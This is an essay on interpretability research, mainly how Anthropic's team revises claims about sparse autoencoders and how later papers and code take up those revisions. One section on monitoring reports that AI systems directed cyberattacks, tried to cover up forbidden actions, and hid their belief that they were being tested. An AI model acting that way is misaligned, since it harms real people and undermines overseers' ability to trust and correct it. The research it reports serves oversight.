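These results weaken the claim that models are sparse enough to interpret, but they don't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if every one had a clear function. The group counted neurons without interpreting them, and it plans to test the 90 percent figure in a separate study.

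These measurements also don't show how many features a model has, and superposition is a claim about that number. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, there could be superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, all of which write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Unless a great many of them write the same few thousand things, what they write must overlap. The 2026 work on neurons mainly challenges the idea that MLP layers pack unrelated features into the same neurons. The dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* came from the residual stream, where that challenge is much weaker.

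### The December 2026 priorities

Readable neurons would be only a start toward the team's larger goal, because a complete explanation also has to cover how they interact on any input. In his July 2024 review of the field's hurdles, Olah was fairly optimistic about understanding the whole model from its parts. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Over the previous year, the team had substantially shifted its priorities towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

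The team now focuses on monitoring models for misaligned behavior that the models don't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize, but at several levels of abstraction rather than only that of small components.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this becomes less useful as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative for monitoring than an earlier model's. AI systems, including Claude, have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators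 want to know what the model was "thinking", which its output may not reveal.

Lindsey considers translating a model's internal activity into text a more tractable approach. The team's main method for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, with a written description in place of the list of features:

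1. A copy of the language model receives an activation vector and describes it in words.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. But the training, like that of SAEs, directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truth or readability, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the vector and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

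The change of priorities is closest to supersession, but it doesn't fit any of the five kinds of revision exactly, because a goal can't be true or false. Lindsey doesn't call complete explanation impossible, and his reasons would justify much of the shift even if the old program had been going well. The technical results suggest that it wasn't going well. In its August study of interference weights, for example, the team hadn't made even a tiny one-layer model sparse enough to read.

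### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that over the previous year they had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They now work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and for which their skills are most useful, and they measure progress by experiment. They also argued that interpretability can have a large impact without a nearly complete understanding of models.

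DeepMind's change had more to do with disappointing results. The team had already cut back its work on SAEs after they did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes the team's move from SAEs to a broader program of language-model research that includes auditing models for misalignment and improving the monitoring of AI systems.

The two changes aren't independent evidence that complete explanation is the wrong goal. Nanda began his talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with work by Anthropic's team on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being evaluated, which had influenced his thinking. Both teams also needed safety tools that work on current models.

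DeepMind's approach depends more explicitly on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for later safety problems. Anthropic's team used one for its natural language autoencoders, an auditing benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the autoencoders did better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Such a test shows whether a tool finds planted problems, but problems that arise on their own may look different. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a November 2026 reply to Goodfire, a LessWrong user called testingthewaters recalls that the team hoped, in its 2021 framework, to anticipate safety problems in models nobody had built yet. A complete explanation might have made that possible, and it's hard to design a proxy task for an unforeseen problem.

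## How articles on the site are changed after publication

When Anthropic's team revises a claim, it usually does so on a new page and leaves the old one at its original address. Someone who reaches the old page through a search or a citation learns of the revision only if the team has marked it there. The team has sometimes added a notice, corrected the text or appended a comment, but for many of the revisions in the earlier sections it did none of these.

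### Notices that link forward

The most visible kind of mark is a notice added after publication. Anthropic inserted one on the January 2024 page, directly under the heading of the note that recommended ghost grads: "Our views on ghost grads have changed. See the March 2024 update." The February 2024 page has the same notice above its item on ghost grads, and an almost identically worded one about Beta1 and pruning.

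The notices leave the old text intact, so anyone can still read what the team recommended in January. But they don't show whether the team now thinks better or worse of the method, and they are undated. They can't be older than the March update they mention, and nothing else on the pages narrows down the date.

The January notice also refers readers to the March note without mentioning the February item, in which Anthropic's Tom Conerly reported a bug in the team's ghost grads code. The March note mentions bug fixes in general but not that one. The February item is arguably more useful than the March note to someone who had implemented the method from the January description.

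Anthropic's March note says the newer training process will be published in "a future update", but it has no notice that the April update did so. The April page also has no notice about the January 2025 recipe that replaced the one it describes. All three notices lead to the same March note, so they may come from a single round of edits rather than from a rule that the team follows.

### Corrections in the text

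The team changed the text of the January 2025 page and added a note about the change. The page describes how to train an SAE, including the random starting values for its decoder weights. According to the note, an earlier version drew these values from between −1/n and 1/n, when the limits should have been −1/√n and 1/√n. Here *n* is the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

The size of the error depends on *n*. For *n* = 4,096, the square root is 64, so the correct limit is 1/64, or about 0.0156. The published limit was 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, which is 64 times too small. For *n* = 16,384, it would be 128 times too small.

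The error also makes the starting length of each feature direction depend on *n*. The correct formula gives a length of about 0.58 for any *n*, while the wrong one gives about 0.009 for *n* = 4,096 and less for wider models. In an ordinary SAE, the recipe makes the encoder a scaled copy of the decoder, so at *n* = 4,096 both would have started 64 times too small.

Training might have repaired this quickly. The recipe's default step size is 0.0002, and the Adam algorithm typically moves a weight by up to about that much per step, so it could close the gap in roughly 80 steps. The practical harm may have been small, although the recipe relies on carefully chosen starting values to keep features alive.

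The note gives both formulas, so people who copied the recipe can check their code against it. The ghost grads notices are less specific. But this note is also undated, so readers can't tell from the page how long the wrong formula was online.

The team's 2021 framework for transformer circuits has a more elaborate correction. One of its diagrams showed how strongly the attention heads in a model's second layer read what the heads in the first layer had written. The team measured this by multiplying the heads' matrices and taking the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save computing time, a library the team had written changed the order of the matrices. That is harmless for some quantities, such as the sum of the diagonal entries, but not for this norm. A small case makes the difference clear:

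- A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0], with a semicolon between the rows
- AB = [0 0; 0 0], with norm 0
- BA = [0 1; 0 0], with norm 1

The wrong diagram is still in the article, under a box labeled "Correction" that refers readers to a comment at the end. The comment explains the bug and gives a new diagram, in which two of the heads responsible for induction also depend on a second first-layer head. The team acknowledged that this affects how to read that part of the article, but the caption under the old diagram still says that only one first-layer head matters.

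### Comments and digests

Articles on the Thread can have a section for comments and replications near the end. Outside researchers write many of the comments, but the team also uses the section to revise its own work. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah's finding that the neat shapes in toy models depend on "feature pressure" first appeared as a comment on the 2022 article. The comment is far below the passage it qualifies and is more tentative than the version in the May 2023 update.

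In the May 2023 update, Anthropic included a digest of recent comments on four articles, explaining that some comments arrive long after an article is published and "might not be seen". The January 2024 update had another digest, which covered only *Towards Monosemanticity*.

A digest helps people who follow the updates, but not someone who opens an old article and stops before the comments. It can also help date a comment. The comment on feature pressure is undated, but it must have been online by the time the May 2023 update called it "recent". Olah dated his own comment, a summary of follow-up research on the 2021 framework, by writing that it described the situation "as of February 2023", so later readers can tell that it may be out of date.

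### Revised claims without a mark

In July 2023, Anthropic reported that the unexplained middle regime in the January 2023 article on memorization by Henighan and colleagues was an artefact of failed optimization. The article has a long comment section but no notice of this finding.

One comment on the article could easily mislead a reader looking for the team's July 2023 explanation of the middle regime. Olah and Henighan wrote it under the heading "Optimization Failures in 2D", but it concerns small datasets, where the data points sometimes settle on two circles instead of one. The May 2023 update had announced this comment, so the team had recently used the comments to add a result and could have added the July finding there too. Anthropic's separate summary of the article avoids the problem by accident, because Henighan and colleagues list only the memorizing and generalizing regimes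 in it.

The table covers twelve claims from the Thread that the team has since revised. It includes replaced methods as well as errors.

| Original claim | Revising note | Mark on the original page | Date of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost grads work much better than resampling (January 2024) | February and March 2024 | Notice linking to March | Unknown, not before March 2024 |
| Ghost grads are a big improvement on one-layer models (February 2024) | March 2024 | Notice linking to March | Unknown, not before March 2024 |
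| Beta1 and pruning improve training (February 2024) | March 2024 | Notice linking to March | Unknown, not before March 2024 |
| Starting weights lie between −1/n and 1/n (January 2025) | Same page | Corrected text and a note | Unknown |
| Only one first-layer head matters to the second layer (2021) | Comment on the same page | Correction box and comment | Unknown |
| The number of features hardly affects the shapes, if it is large enough (2022) | Comment, then May 2023 | Comment | Unknown, not after May 2023 |
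| The middle regime is unexplained (January 2023) | July 2023 | None | – |
| A skip-trigram model shows attention head superposition (May 2023) | July 2023 | None | – |
| A sum describes how networks compress ideal weights (May 2023) | July 2025 | None | – |
| Predicting later activations makes circuit analysis much easier (January 2024) | July 2025 | None | – |
| The tanh penalty no longer seems promising (February 2024) | August 2024 and January 2025 | None | – |
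| The April 2024 recipe is the current way to train SAEs | January 2025 | None | – |

The revised claims marked with a notice are mostly training advice and plain errors. Most of the revised claims about what a network is doing have no notice, and those revisions are harder to summarize in one line. In July 2023, for example, the team wrote only that it no longer felt certain about the label "attention head superposition", and a notice would have had to convey that doubt without overstating it.

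That excuse doesn't work for the tanh penalty, which the team set aside in February 2024 and brought back in its January 2025 recipe. Anthropic doesn't mention the earlier note there, so readers won't learn of the change from either page. The February page could also mislead readers because two of its other items do have notices, so they may reasonably assume that the team has checked the whole page and still stands by the rest.

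Some edits are not marked, and even an attentive reader can't detect them from the current text alone. For example, the "ground truth" sentence in the 2022 article on toy models was added after publication. It makes a more confident claim about the article's central idea, and readers can identify it as an addition only by comparing the article with its September 2022 text.

The team has been more open about some recent additions. For example, it labeled an edit to its April 2025 note on dense features, and it credited Peigné after publishing the October 2025 note.

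### Version histories elsewhere

Articles on the Thread have a publication date but no version number, date of last change or public list of changes. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) thanks three readers for reporting typos and broken links but doesn't say which passages the team fixed. Its recommended citation lists only the authors, title, year and web address, so it doesn't show which version of the text a paper is citing.

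The articles also generally lack a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for a document. Some pages still show the placeholder "No DOI yet" from the journal Distill's template. A DOI would keep citations working if the site moved, but the publisher could still change the text without changing the DOI.

Every Distill article had a repository on GitHub, a site that stores files together with the history of their changes, according to the journal's review of its first year (Distill, 2018). When Distill published an article, it took over the repository to preserve it and made it public, along with the peer reviews. Readers could then see how the article had changed since publication and propose corrections. Every article also ended with a section on updates and corrections that told readers where to report mistakes.

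Olah and Shan Carter, both on Anthropic's team, helped found Distill, so the team knows this system well. The Thread kept the look of Distill's articles and the invited comments but not the public repositories. When Distill's editors explained why it had stopped accepting submissions, they recommended publishing on standalone websites, and the examples they praised used the Distill template and GitHub's free hosting. An author who does the same with a public repository gets a version history at no extra cost.

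The preprint server arXiv has a simpler system, in which authors can replace a paper at any time and each replacement gets a new version number and date. Earlier versions stay available, so a citation can name the exact version. The drawback for the Thread is that arXiv doesn't support interactive articles, as Distill's editors noted.

The team also posts some of its articles on arXiv, which lets readers date the original wording of the toy-model article. This works only if the team posts the preprint promptly. The preprint of *Scaling Monosemanticity* came two years after the article, so it preserves the 2026 text, which may differ from what people cited in between.

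Scientific journals vary in how much they record. *Browse annotations*, the public log of the biology journal eLife, lists even typo corrections in an abstract as a new version. The journal policy *Errata, corrections, and retractions* allows editors to fix typos and formatting directly, but requires a citable notice for serious errors, with the notice and the article linking to each other. The ghost grads notices meet only part of that standard. They link the old page to the new one, but have no identifier or date of their own to cite.

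### Anthropic's record of policy changes

Anthropic keeps a much better record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. As of late April 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed seven versions on the policy's web page with their effective dates. For three of them, it also provided a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous version. It issued version 2.2 mainly to amend a footnote about which insiders its security standard covers.

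The page also records old goals, and when and why they changed. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes as a public list of specific safety goals. In an entry dated April 2, Anthropic reported that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research and development projects, which the company replaced with more detailed goals for the projects now under way.

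Anthropic promised to log all further changes on the page and in the policy document. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026 has a version number on its cover and a changelog at the end.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interpretability team, because a safety policy, unlike an initialization formula, is a public commitment, and outsiders need to know if a company weakens it. Still, Anthropic documented a change to a footnote in the policy with a version number, a date and a redline, but used one undated line for a formula that was wrong by a factor of 64. The team could adopt a much lighter form of the same practice. Getty's *Updates & Revisions*, a model page for web publications, gives ordinary readers a short dated list of changes and leaves the details to a public repository.

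### Web archives and changing pages

Without a version history, readers have to rely on web archives to date a change. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, for example, saves dated copies of pages. If a copy from January 20 had the wrong formula and one from February 10 had the right one, the team must have corrected it between those dates. Comparing copies can't date a change more precisely than the gap between them, and it misses any wording that was added and then replaced within that gap.

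Archived copies can also be incomplete. Many articles on the Thread have interactive diagrams that load their data separately, and an archive may have saved that data on another day or not at all. Plain-text copies are even riskier because they can lose lists and formulas. The March 2024 note names the withdrawn training methods in a list, so someone reading a copy without that list would learn that the team had changed its mind but not which methods it had withdrawn.

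Research on citations suggests that cited web pages often change and that archives often lack copies of the earlier versions. In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Shawn Jones and colleagues examined links from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012 to ordinary web pages, such as project sites and blogs. They searched 19 web archives for copies that matched each page's content around the time the citing article was published. They found such copies for only about 30 percent of the links, and in over 75 percent of those cases the content of the live page had since changed.

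These figures probably overstate the problem for the Thread, because its articles mostly stay as they were, while a project's home page is meant to change. A well-known site is also likely to have more archived copies than an average one. The 75 percent figure includes changes that wouldn't matter to someone who cited the page. The 30 percent figure is more worrying here, because a reader who suspects a change often can't check. Authors who cite a page on the Thread can ask an archive to save it that day and cite the saved copy as well.

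### Quiet edits

There is a reasonable case for editing a page informally. Someone who wants to train an SAE needs the right formula, which is easier to get from one current text than from a faulty recipe with an erratum elsewhere. The team is also more likely to fix small mistakes if edits are quick, and formal errata would be out of keeping with such informal updates.

Morrison (2022) makes the wider argument that online papers don't need to stay fixed. *Self-Correction and Updating in Astronomical Papers*, an editorial in a journal for observers of variable stars, points out that most projects are never truly finished and that papers no longer printed on paper could change along with them.

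The main objection to unrecorded edits is that other people's work refers to the old text. If a paper criticizes a sentence that the team has since softened, the criticism looks like a misreading. If someone's experiment failed because the article originally gave a wrong formula, they may blame themselves or the method. Unrecorded edits also make it harder to judge the team's foresight. A prediction counts for more if readers know that the team wrote it before the result came in. Readers also need to know whether the team hedged a claim before or after the result, because a single "probably" can determine whether a later finding contradicts the article.

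These objections are to missing records, not to editing. The January 2025 correction put the right formula in the text and quoted the wrong one above it. This helped both new readers and people who had used the old version, and the only thing missing was a date. For changes of view, a notice like the one on ghost grads would be enough if it included a date and a few words on what had changed, such as "no longer recommended". Fixing typos without a notice seems harmless.

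Only people who reopen the page will see a correction notice, however good it is. Someone who saved the recipe in January 2025, or copied its formula from another group's code, would miss it.

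## Whether citing papers and code take up the revisions

Researchers outside Anthropic have taken up some revisions and missed others. Better training settings spread well once a shared software library included them, often without credit to the update they came from. The withdrawal of ghost grads, a method for reviving dead features, has had less effect. At least one group was still training with ghost grads at the end of 2025, and others use the name for a different method.

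The evidence comes mainly from fourteen papers published after three of the revisions. Nine mention ghost grads, three discuss attention head superposition, and two train ordinary SAEs, which the April 2024 recipe improved. The first nine were top results in three arXiv searches in early December 2026, the next three came from a fourth search, and the last two came from searches for other things. The sample can show examples of how papers treat the revisions, but it is too small and haphazard to show how common each treatment is. The comparison also covers only the passages or reference lists where a paper deals with the claim, so some papers may mention a revision elsewhere.

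### Ghost grads in later papers

Only the oldest of the nine, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (May 2024), cites later doubts about ghost grads alongside the original note. It describes the method and adds that recent results showed it to be "suboptimal". It cites Google DeepMind's test and Anthropic's April 2024 update, but not the March note that withdrew the recommendation. "Suboptimal" fits DeepMind's result better, since the April update says only that the team no longer used ghost grads because so few of its features died.

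Later papers mostly repeat the January 2024 view. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (December 2024) includes ghost grads as a training option and explains in a footnote that they were introduced as an improvement on resampling. A year later, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) trains SAEs with up to 8,192 features on every layer of a six-layer chemistry model. It adds ghost grads to reduce dead features and cites the January note.

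This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic still held in March that ghost grads had improved its earlier training process. The chemistry paper kept part of that process, including the rule that every feature direction has length 1, so ghost grads may have helped there too. But the April recipe might have made ghost grads and the extra computation they require unnecessary.

In its passage on ghost grads, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the January note but not the March revision. It still helps explain when the method works, which had puzzled Anthropic's team, and does so in more detail than the March note. The paper separates features that are dead from the start, because of how the activations are distributed, from features that die during training. Subtracting the average activation fixes the first problem.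 Ghost grads don't fix it, but on some models they partly help with the second.

The omission affects the argument of *Aligned Training* (2026), which introduces a method that prevents features from dying. The paper contrasts this method with "standard approaches", which it says deal with dead features only afterwards. It lists resampling, ghost grads and auxiliary losses (extra terms in the training loss), but not the April 2024 recipe, which also prevented most features from dying, at least in the team's smaller SAEs. The new method reduced dead features from about 20 percent in the paper's ordinary SAEs to nearly zero. A comparison with the April recipe would show how much of that gain is new.

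### One name for two methods

Several papers use the name "ghost grads" for AuxK, a method from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described AuxK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* as an auxiliary loss similar to ghost grads. Both methods train dead features to predict what the live features fail to reconstruct. But AuxK uses only a limited number of dead features, typically the 512 with the highest values, and omits the exponential function and elaborate rescaling used in ghost grads. It increases computation by about 10 percent.

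In OpenAI's largest SAE, only 7 percent of the 16 million features were dead, compared with up to 90 percent in smaller tests without any remedy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to AuxK together with starting each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. They credit Anthropic's April recipe, which starts the weights the same way, as concurrent work.

The two names soon became mixed up. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses "Ghost Grad" by default and cites Anthropic's January note as conceptually similar, but the loss it describes is essentially OpenAI's. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) credits ghost gradients to the OpenAI paper. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes Anthropic's method but credits it to Templeton and colleagues instead of Jermyn and Templeton,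 who wrote the January note.

This makes the withdrawal harder to apply. Someone who reads the March note might conclude that a paper using "Ghost Grad" relies on a discredited method, when it uses a different one that Anthropic never recommended or withdrew. Good results with AuxK might also persuade someone to try the original ghost grads. It would be more useful for these papers to describe their method clearly than to cite the March note.

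### Ghost grads in outside code

Outside programmers adopted ghost grads within days of the January update. Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each in a forum post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Each took 3 hours to train and needed only 300 million tokens, whereas training an SAE with 50,000 features on a billion tokens had recently taken 20 hours. Bloom attributed the improvement to ghost grads and two other pieces of advice: raising the learning rate gradually at the start and choosing a better starting value for one of the SAE's constants.

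The day after the post appeared, someone pointed out an error in Bloom's code for ghost grads. If a dead feature's value before the ReLU is −3, the method should give it a strength of e⁻³, or about 0.05, which grows as the value rises. Bloom's code applied a ReLU first, which turned every negative value into 0 and made the strength e⁰, or 1. The extra loss term therefore did nothing to raise the value, and the feature stayed dead.

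Bloom recorded the error at the top of the post and ran new experiments. The SAEs were still quite good, and in layers 6 to 11 every feature was alive. But the later layers had few dead features simply because the new SAEs were smaller, so Bloom's first explanation was wrong for these SAEs. A correct version of ghost grads did reduce the number of dead features further, as Anthropic had said it could.

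Bloom's two updates are more informative than Anthropic's notices because they give the faulty formula and explain what changed. But further down, the post still says that the share of dead features is much lower than one could get without ghost grads. The updates also concern only Bloom's code and don't mention that Anthropic later withdrew the recommendation. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), which appeared more than a year after the post, lists both the post and the January note in its references.

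As with the bug Anthropic reported in February 2024, the SAEs looked good even though the code didn't match the published method. People who copied ghost grads could therefore get good results without noticing that they had copied them incorrectly or didn't need them.

*A note on ghost grads*, an undated tutorial, reports a subtler mistake than Bloom's in a couple of independent implementations. An SAE adds a constant vector to its reconstruction, and these implementations also added it to the dead features' output. If the missing part of the reconstruction is (0, 1) and the constant is (0.5, 0.5), the dead features learn to produce (−0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1).

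The tutorial doesn't mention the withdrawal, but it links to the heading of the ghost grads note on the January page, right above Anthropic's notice. Readers will see that the team has changed its mind if they follow the link, but not if they only use the tutorial's formulas or turn on ghost grads in a library. The open-source library dictionary_learning, for example, added support for ghost grads after a user contributed the code.

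SAELens, a training library that grew out of Bloom's code, removed ghost grads in version 6. The migration guide lists them among rarely used and outdated options. The removal affects everyone who updates the library, including people who would not see a notice on Anthropic's page. But people with older versions can still use ghost grads without any warning.

### The April 2024 recipe in later work

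The same version of SAELens made parts of Anthropic's April 2024 recipe compulsory. It always uses the recipe's starting values for the decoder and includes the lengths of the feature directions in the sparsity penalty. The guide says that using this penalty "is always the right thing to do". Anthropic's team had been more cautious about the recipe, but the library omits its caveats.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) shows how settings can spread through code. It credits SAELens for the training of its SAEs, which help steer a model in several languages, and lists its settings as taken from the code. The table compares these settings with the main defaults in Anthropic's April 2024 update.

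| Setting | April 2024 recipe | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight on the sparsity penalty | 5 | 5 |
| Period over which that weight rises | first 5 percent of training | first 5 percent of training |
| Direction lengths in the penalty | included | included |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Beta1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Period over which the learning rate falls | last 20 percent of training | last 10 percent of training |

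A Beta1 of 0.9 is a common choice, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Unlike the recipe, the paper uses a JumpReLU. Its starting threshold and a second setting were the SAELens defaults before version 6, so the paper probably used an older version of the library. People who never read the update can therefore pick up a revision by using the code, but they can also be left with the settings of a particular release.

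### Older baselines

A new kind of SAE looks better when researchers compare it with a badly trained ordinary one, so the training recipe for the ordinary one matters. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) closely followed the 2023 article for their ordinary SAEs. Their gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable accuracy, even though they gave the ordinary ones 50 percent more features to offset the extra computation that gating requires. The paper came out in April 2024, too early to use that month's recipe.

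Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used both the old and the new recipe in their June 2024 paper. They name the 2023 article as the source of their ordinary SAEs, and for GPT-2 they also used its resampling method, four times per run. For GPT-4, they replaced resampling with a sparsity penalty that rose over the first 5 percent of training, and included the direction lengths in the penalty. They credit both changes to Anthropic's April update, but only in an appendix, so someone who reads only the main text would think that all the ordinary SAEs followed the 2023 recipe.

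In this case the older baseline probably doesn't undermine the conclusion. The ordinary SAEs had few dead features, generally no more than OpenAI's TopK SAEs. At the same reconstruction error, TopK preserved the language model's predictions better for both GPT-2 and GPT-4, though Gao and colleagues were less confident about the GPT-4 runs. They also found that keeping every direction at length 1, a rule Anthropic had dropped, slightly improved their TopK SAEs. Anthropic's change suited SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which TopK SAEs don't have.

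The two papers from late 2026 in the sample still name the 2023 article as their baseline. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, calls the ordinary SAE design "Vanilla" and cites Bricken and colleagues. It adds OpenAI's auxiliary loss only to its TopK SAEs and describes no remedy for dead features in the ordinary ones. If many features died in the ordinary SAEs, part of any advantage for TopK could come from the auxiliary loss rather than the TopK design.

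The other paper, by Ghosh and colleagues, tests how much data SAEs need. It cites the 2023 article but no Circuits Update. Yet the sparsity penalty rises over the first 5,000 steps, about 2 percent of a full run, and the learning rate starts to fall after 80 percent of training, as in the April recipe. These choices may come from the dictionary_learning library, which Ghosh and colleagues used to train their SAEs, but both are common enough to have come from elsewhere. So a paper that cites the 2023 article didn't necessarily use the 2023 method.

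Other researchers have deliberately kept resampling. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that training can get stuck in poor solutions, which it connects to dead features. It argues that resampling helps training escape by pointing these features towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features, training with resampling reached a lower final loss than training without it. The test doesn't compare resampling with the April recipe, so it doesn't show that resampling is still the best choice.

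*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also follows the 2023 resampling method, with several changes. Its version checks for dead features every 1,000 steps, restarts each one from the input with the largest error in the current batch instead of a randomly drawn one, and stops resampling when more than 80 percent of features are dead. Anthropic replaced resampling without finding it wrong, so neither paper needs correcting on this point.

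### The January 2025 recipe and its wrong formula

Anthropic's next recipe spread more slowly. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post from later in 2025, the interpretability community "basically shrugged and ignored it". According to the post, this was because Anthropic had published no code, benchmarks or theoretical justification, because libraries already included Google DeepMind's way of training JumpReLU SAEs, and because most people preferred a design that was easier to train.

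The writer tried Anthropic's method only because a paper needed JumpReLU SAEs for comparison. Training with DeepMind's version had typically taken about 2 billion tokens, and nothing seemed to be working for the first billion. Anthropic's version responded quickly to changes in the sparsity weight and also worked in toy models, where DeepMind's had never worked for the writer. According to the post, SAELens now supported the method. Anthropic's team had described the recipe as a starting point for outside groups, but most of those groups seem to have needed working code.

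The slow start may also have limited the damage from the wrong formula for the starting weights, which Anthropic later corrected by adding a square root. One arXiv search and one web search found no copies of the wrong formula, but neither covered code repositories, where copies are most likely to be.

A later paper, *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), does use the square root. It draws its initial encoder weights from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where *n* is the number of dimensions. For the decoder, it divides these limits by a further 6, the square root of the model's 36 layers. The paper says its starting values generally follow both Anthropic's recipe and *Circuit Tracing*, so it's unclear whether the square root came from the corrected page.

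### Attention head superposition

The attention papers handled their revision better. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) began as a search for real cases of attention head superposition and was published seven months after Anthropic cast doubt on its own skip-trigram example. It reports that the researchers who proposed the idea thought they had found a toy example but later decided it didn't quite fit. It still treats the broader idea as possible, noting that many heads often seem to do the same thing on a particular kind of text.

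A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* pointed out that the skip-trigram task divides naturally between two heads, a division Anthropic's team hadn't thought of. The commenter called the result a cautionary tale, because a computation spread over several heads isn't necessarily compressed.

The other two papers treat attention head superposition as a hypothesis and look for their own evidence. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which". Across 10 million tokens, three heads in the same layer each accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the feature's strength. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) learned separate units of attention and found that about 25 percent of them were spread over several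 heads.

Neither result depends on the skip-trigram model, but the commenter's warning applies to both, since a function can involve several heads without superposition. It matters more whether these papers rule out that possibility than whether they cite the first note or the correction.

### Why uptake differs

Changes to training methods did not consistently spread faster than changes of interpretation, even though a better recipe improves results at once. OpenAI used parts of the April 2024 recipe within two months. The January 2025 recipe also improved results, but its uptake was delayed until someone tried it. Ghost grads are also a training method, and their withdrawal spread less well than the doubts about attention head superposition.

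Part of the reason may be that people have little to gain from dropping a withdrawn method. Someone who misses a better recipe may notice that other groups get better SAEs, but someone who keeps using ghost grads uses extra computing and still gets an SAE that works, so nothing in the result shows that the method is unnecessary. Bloom's SAEs were quite good even though ghost grads weren't working as intended.

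Papers also seem more likely to take up a revision when the revised claim is central to their work. *Summing Up the Facts* looked for attention head superposition, so its researchers had good reason to follow what Anthropic's team wrote about it. The chemistry and image papers used ghost grads as a training setting while studying something else, so their researchers had less reason to check whether the advice still held.

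Papers can take up interpretive revisions quickly when the revisions are relevant to their own argument. Within two months of Anthropic's first tanh experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues cited them as an example of why the usual measurements don't fully capture an SAE's quality. They also had people compare features directly, without knowing which SAE design each came from.

Citation habits probably matter too, though they don't simply favor long articles over short notes. The late 2026 papers cite the 2023 article for ordinary SAEs, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites it when introducing dictionary learning. But several papers cite the January 2024 note on ghost grads by its authors' names. That note has the method's name in its title. The note that withdrew it is called "Update on Dictionary Learning Improvements", which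 doesn't mention ghost grads.

*Open Problems* is a poor test of how well the revisions reach outsiders, because its 29 authors, though from many organizations, include Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. It also dates from January 2025, before several of the most important revisions. When Sharkey and colleagues say that attention heads, like neurons, can serve several purposes, they cite work by Janiak and colleagues, so the claim doesn't depend on Anthropic's skip-trigram model.

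These revisions are only partly comparable to formal retractions. A journal's retraction notice usually repeats the article's title, and databases can link the two, so researchers have a fair chance of learning of the retraction before they cite the article. Outside Anthropic's website, nothing similar connects the January and March notes. But a retraction means that people should stop relying on an article, whereas the March note says that ghost grads had once helped, so a paper that cites only the January note may be out of date without being wrong.
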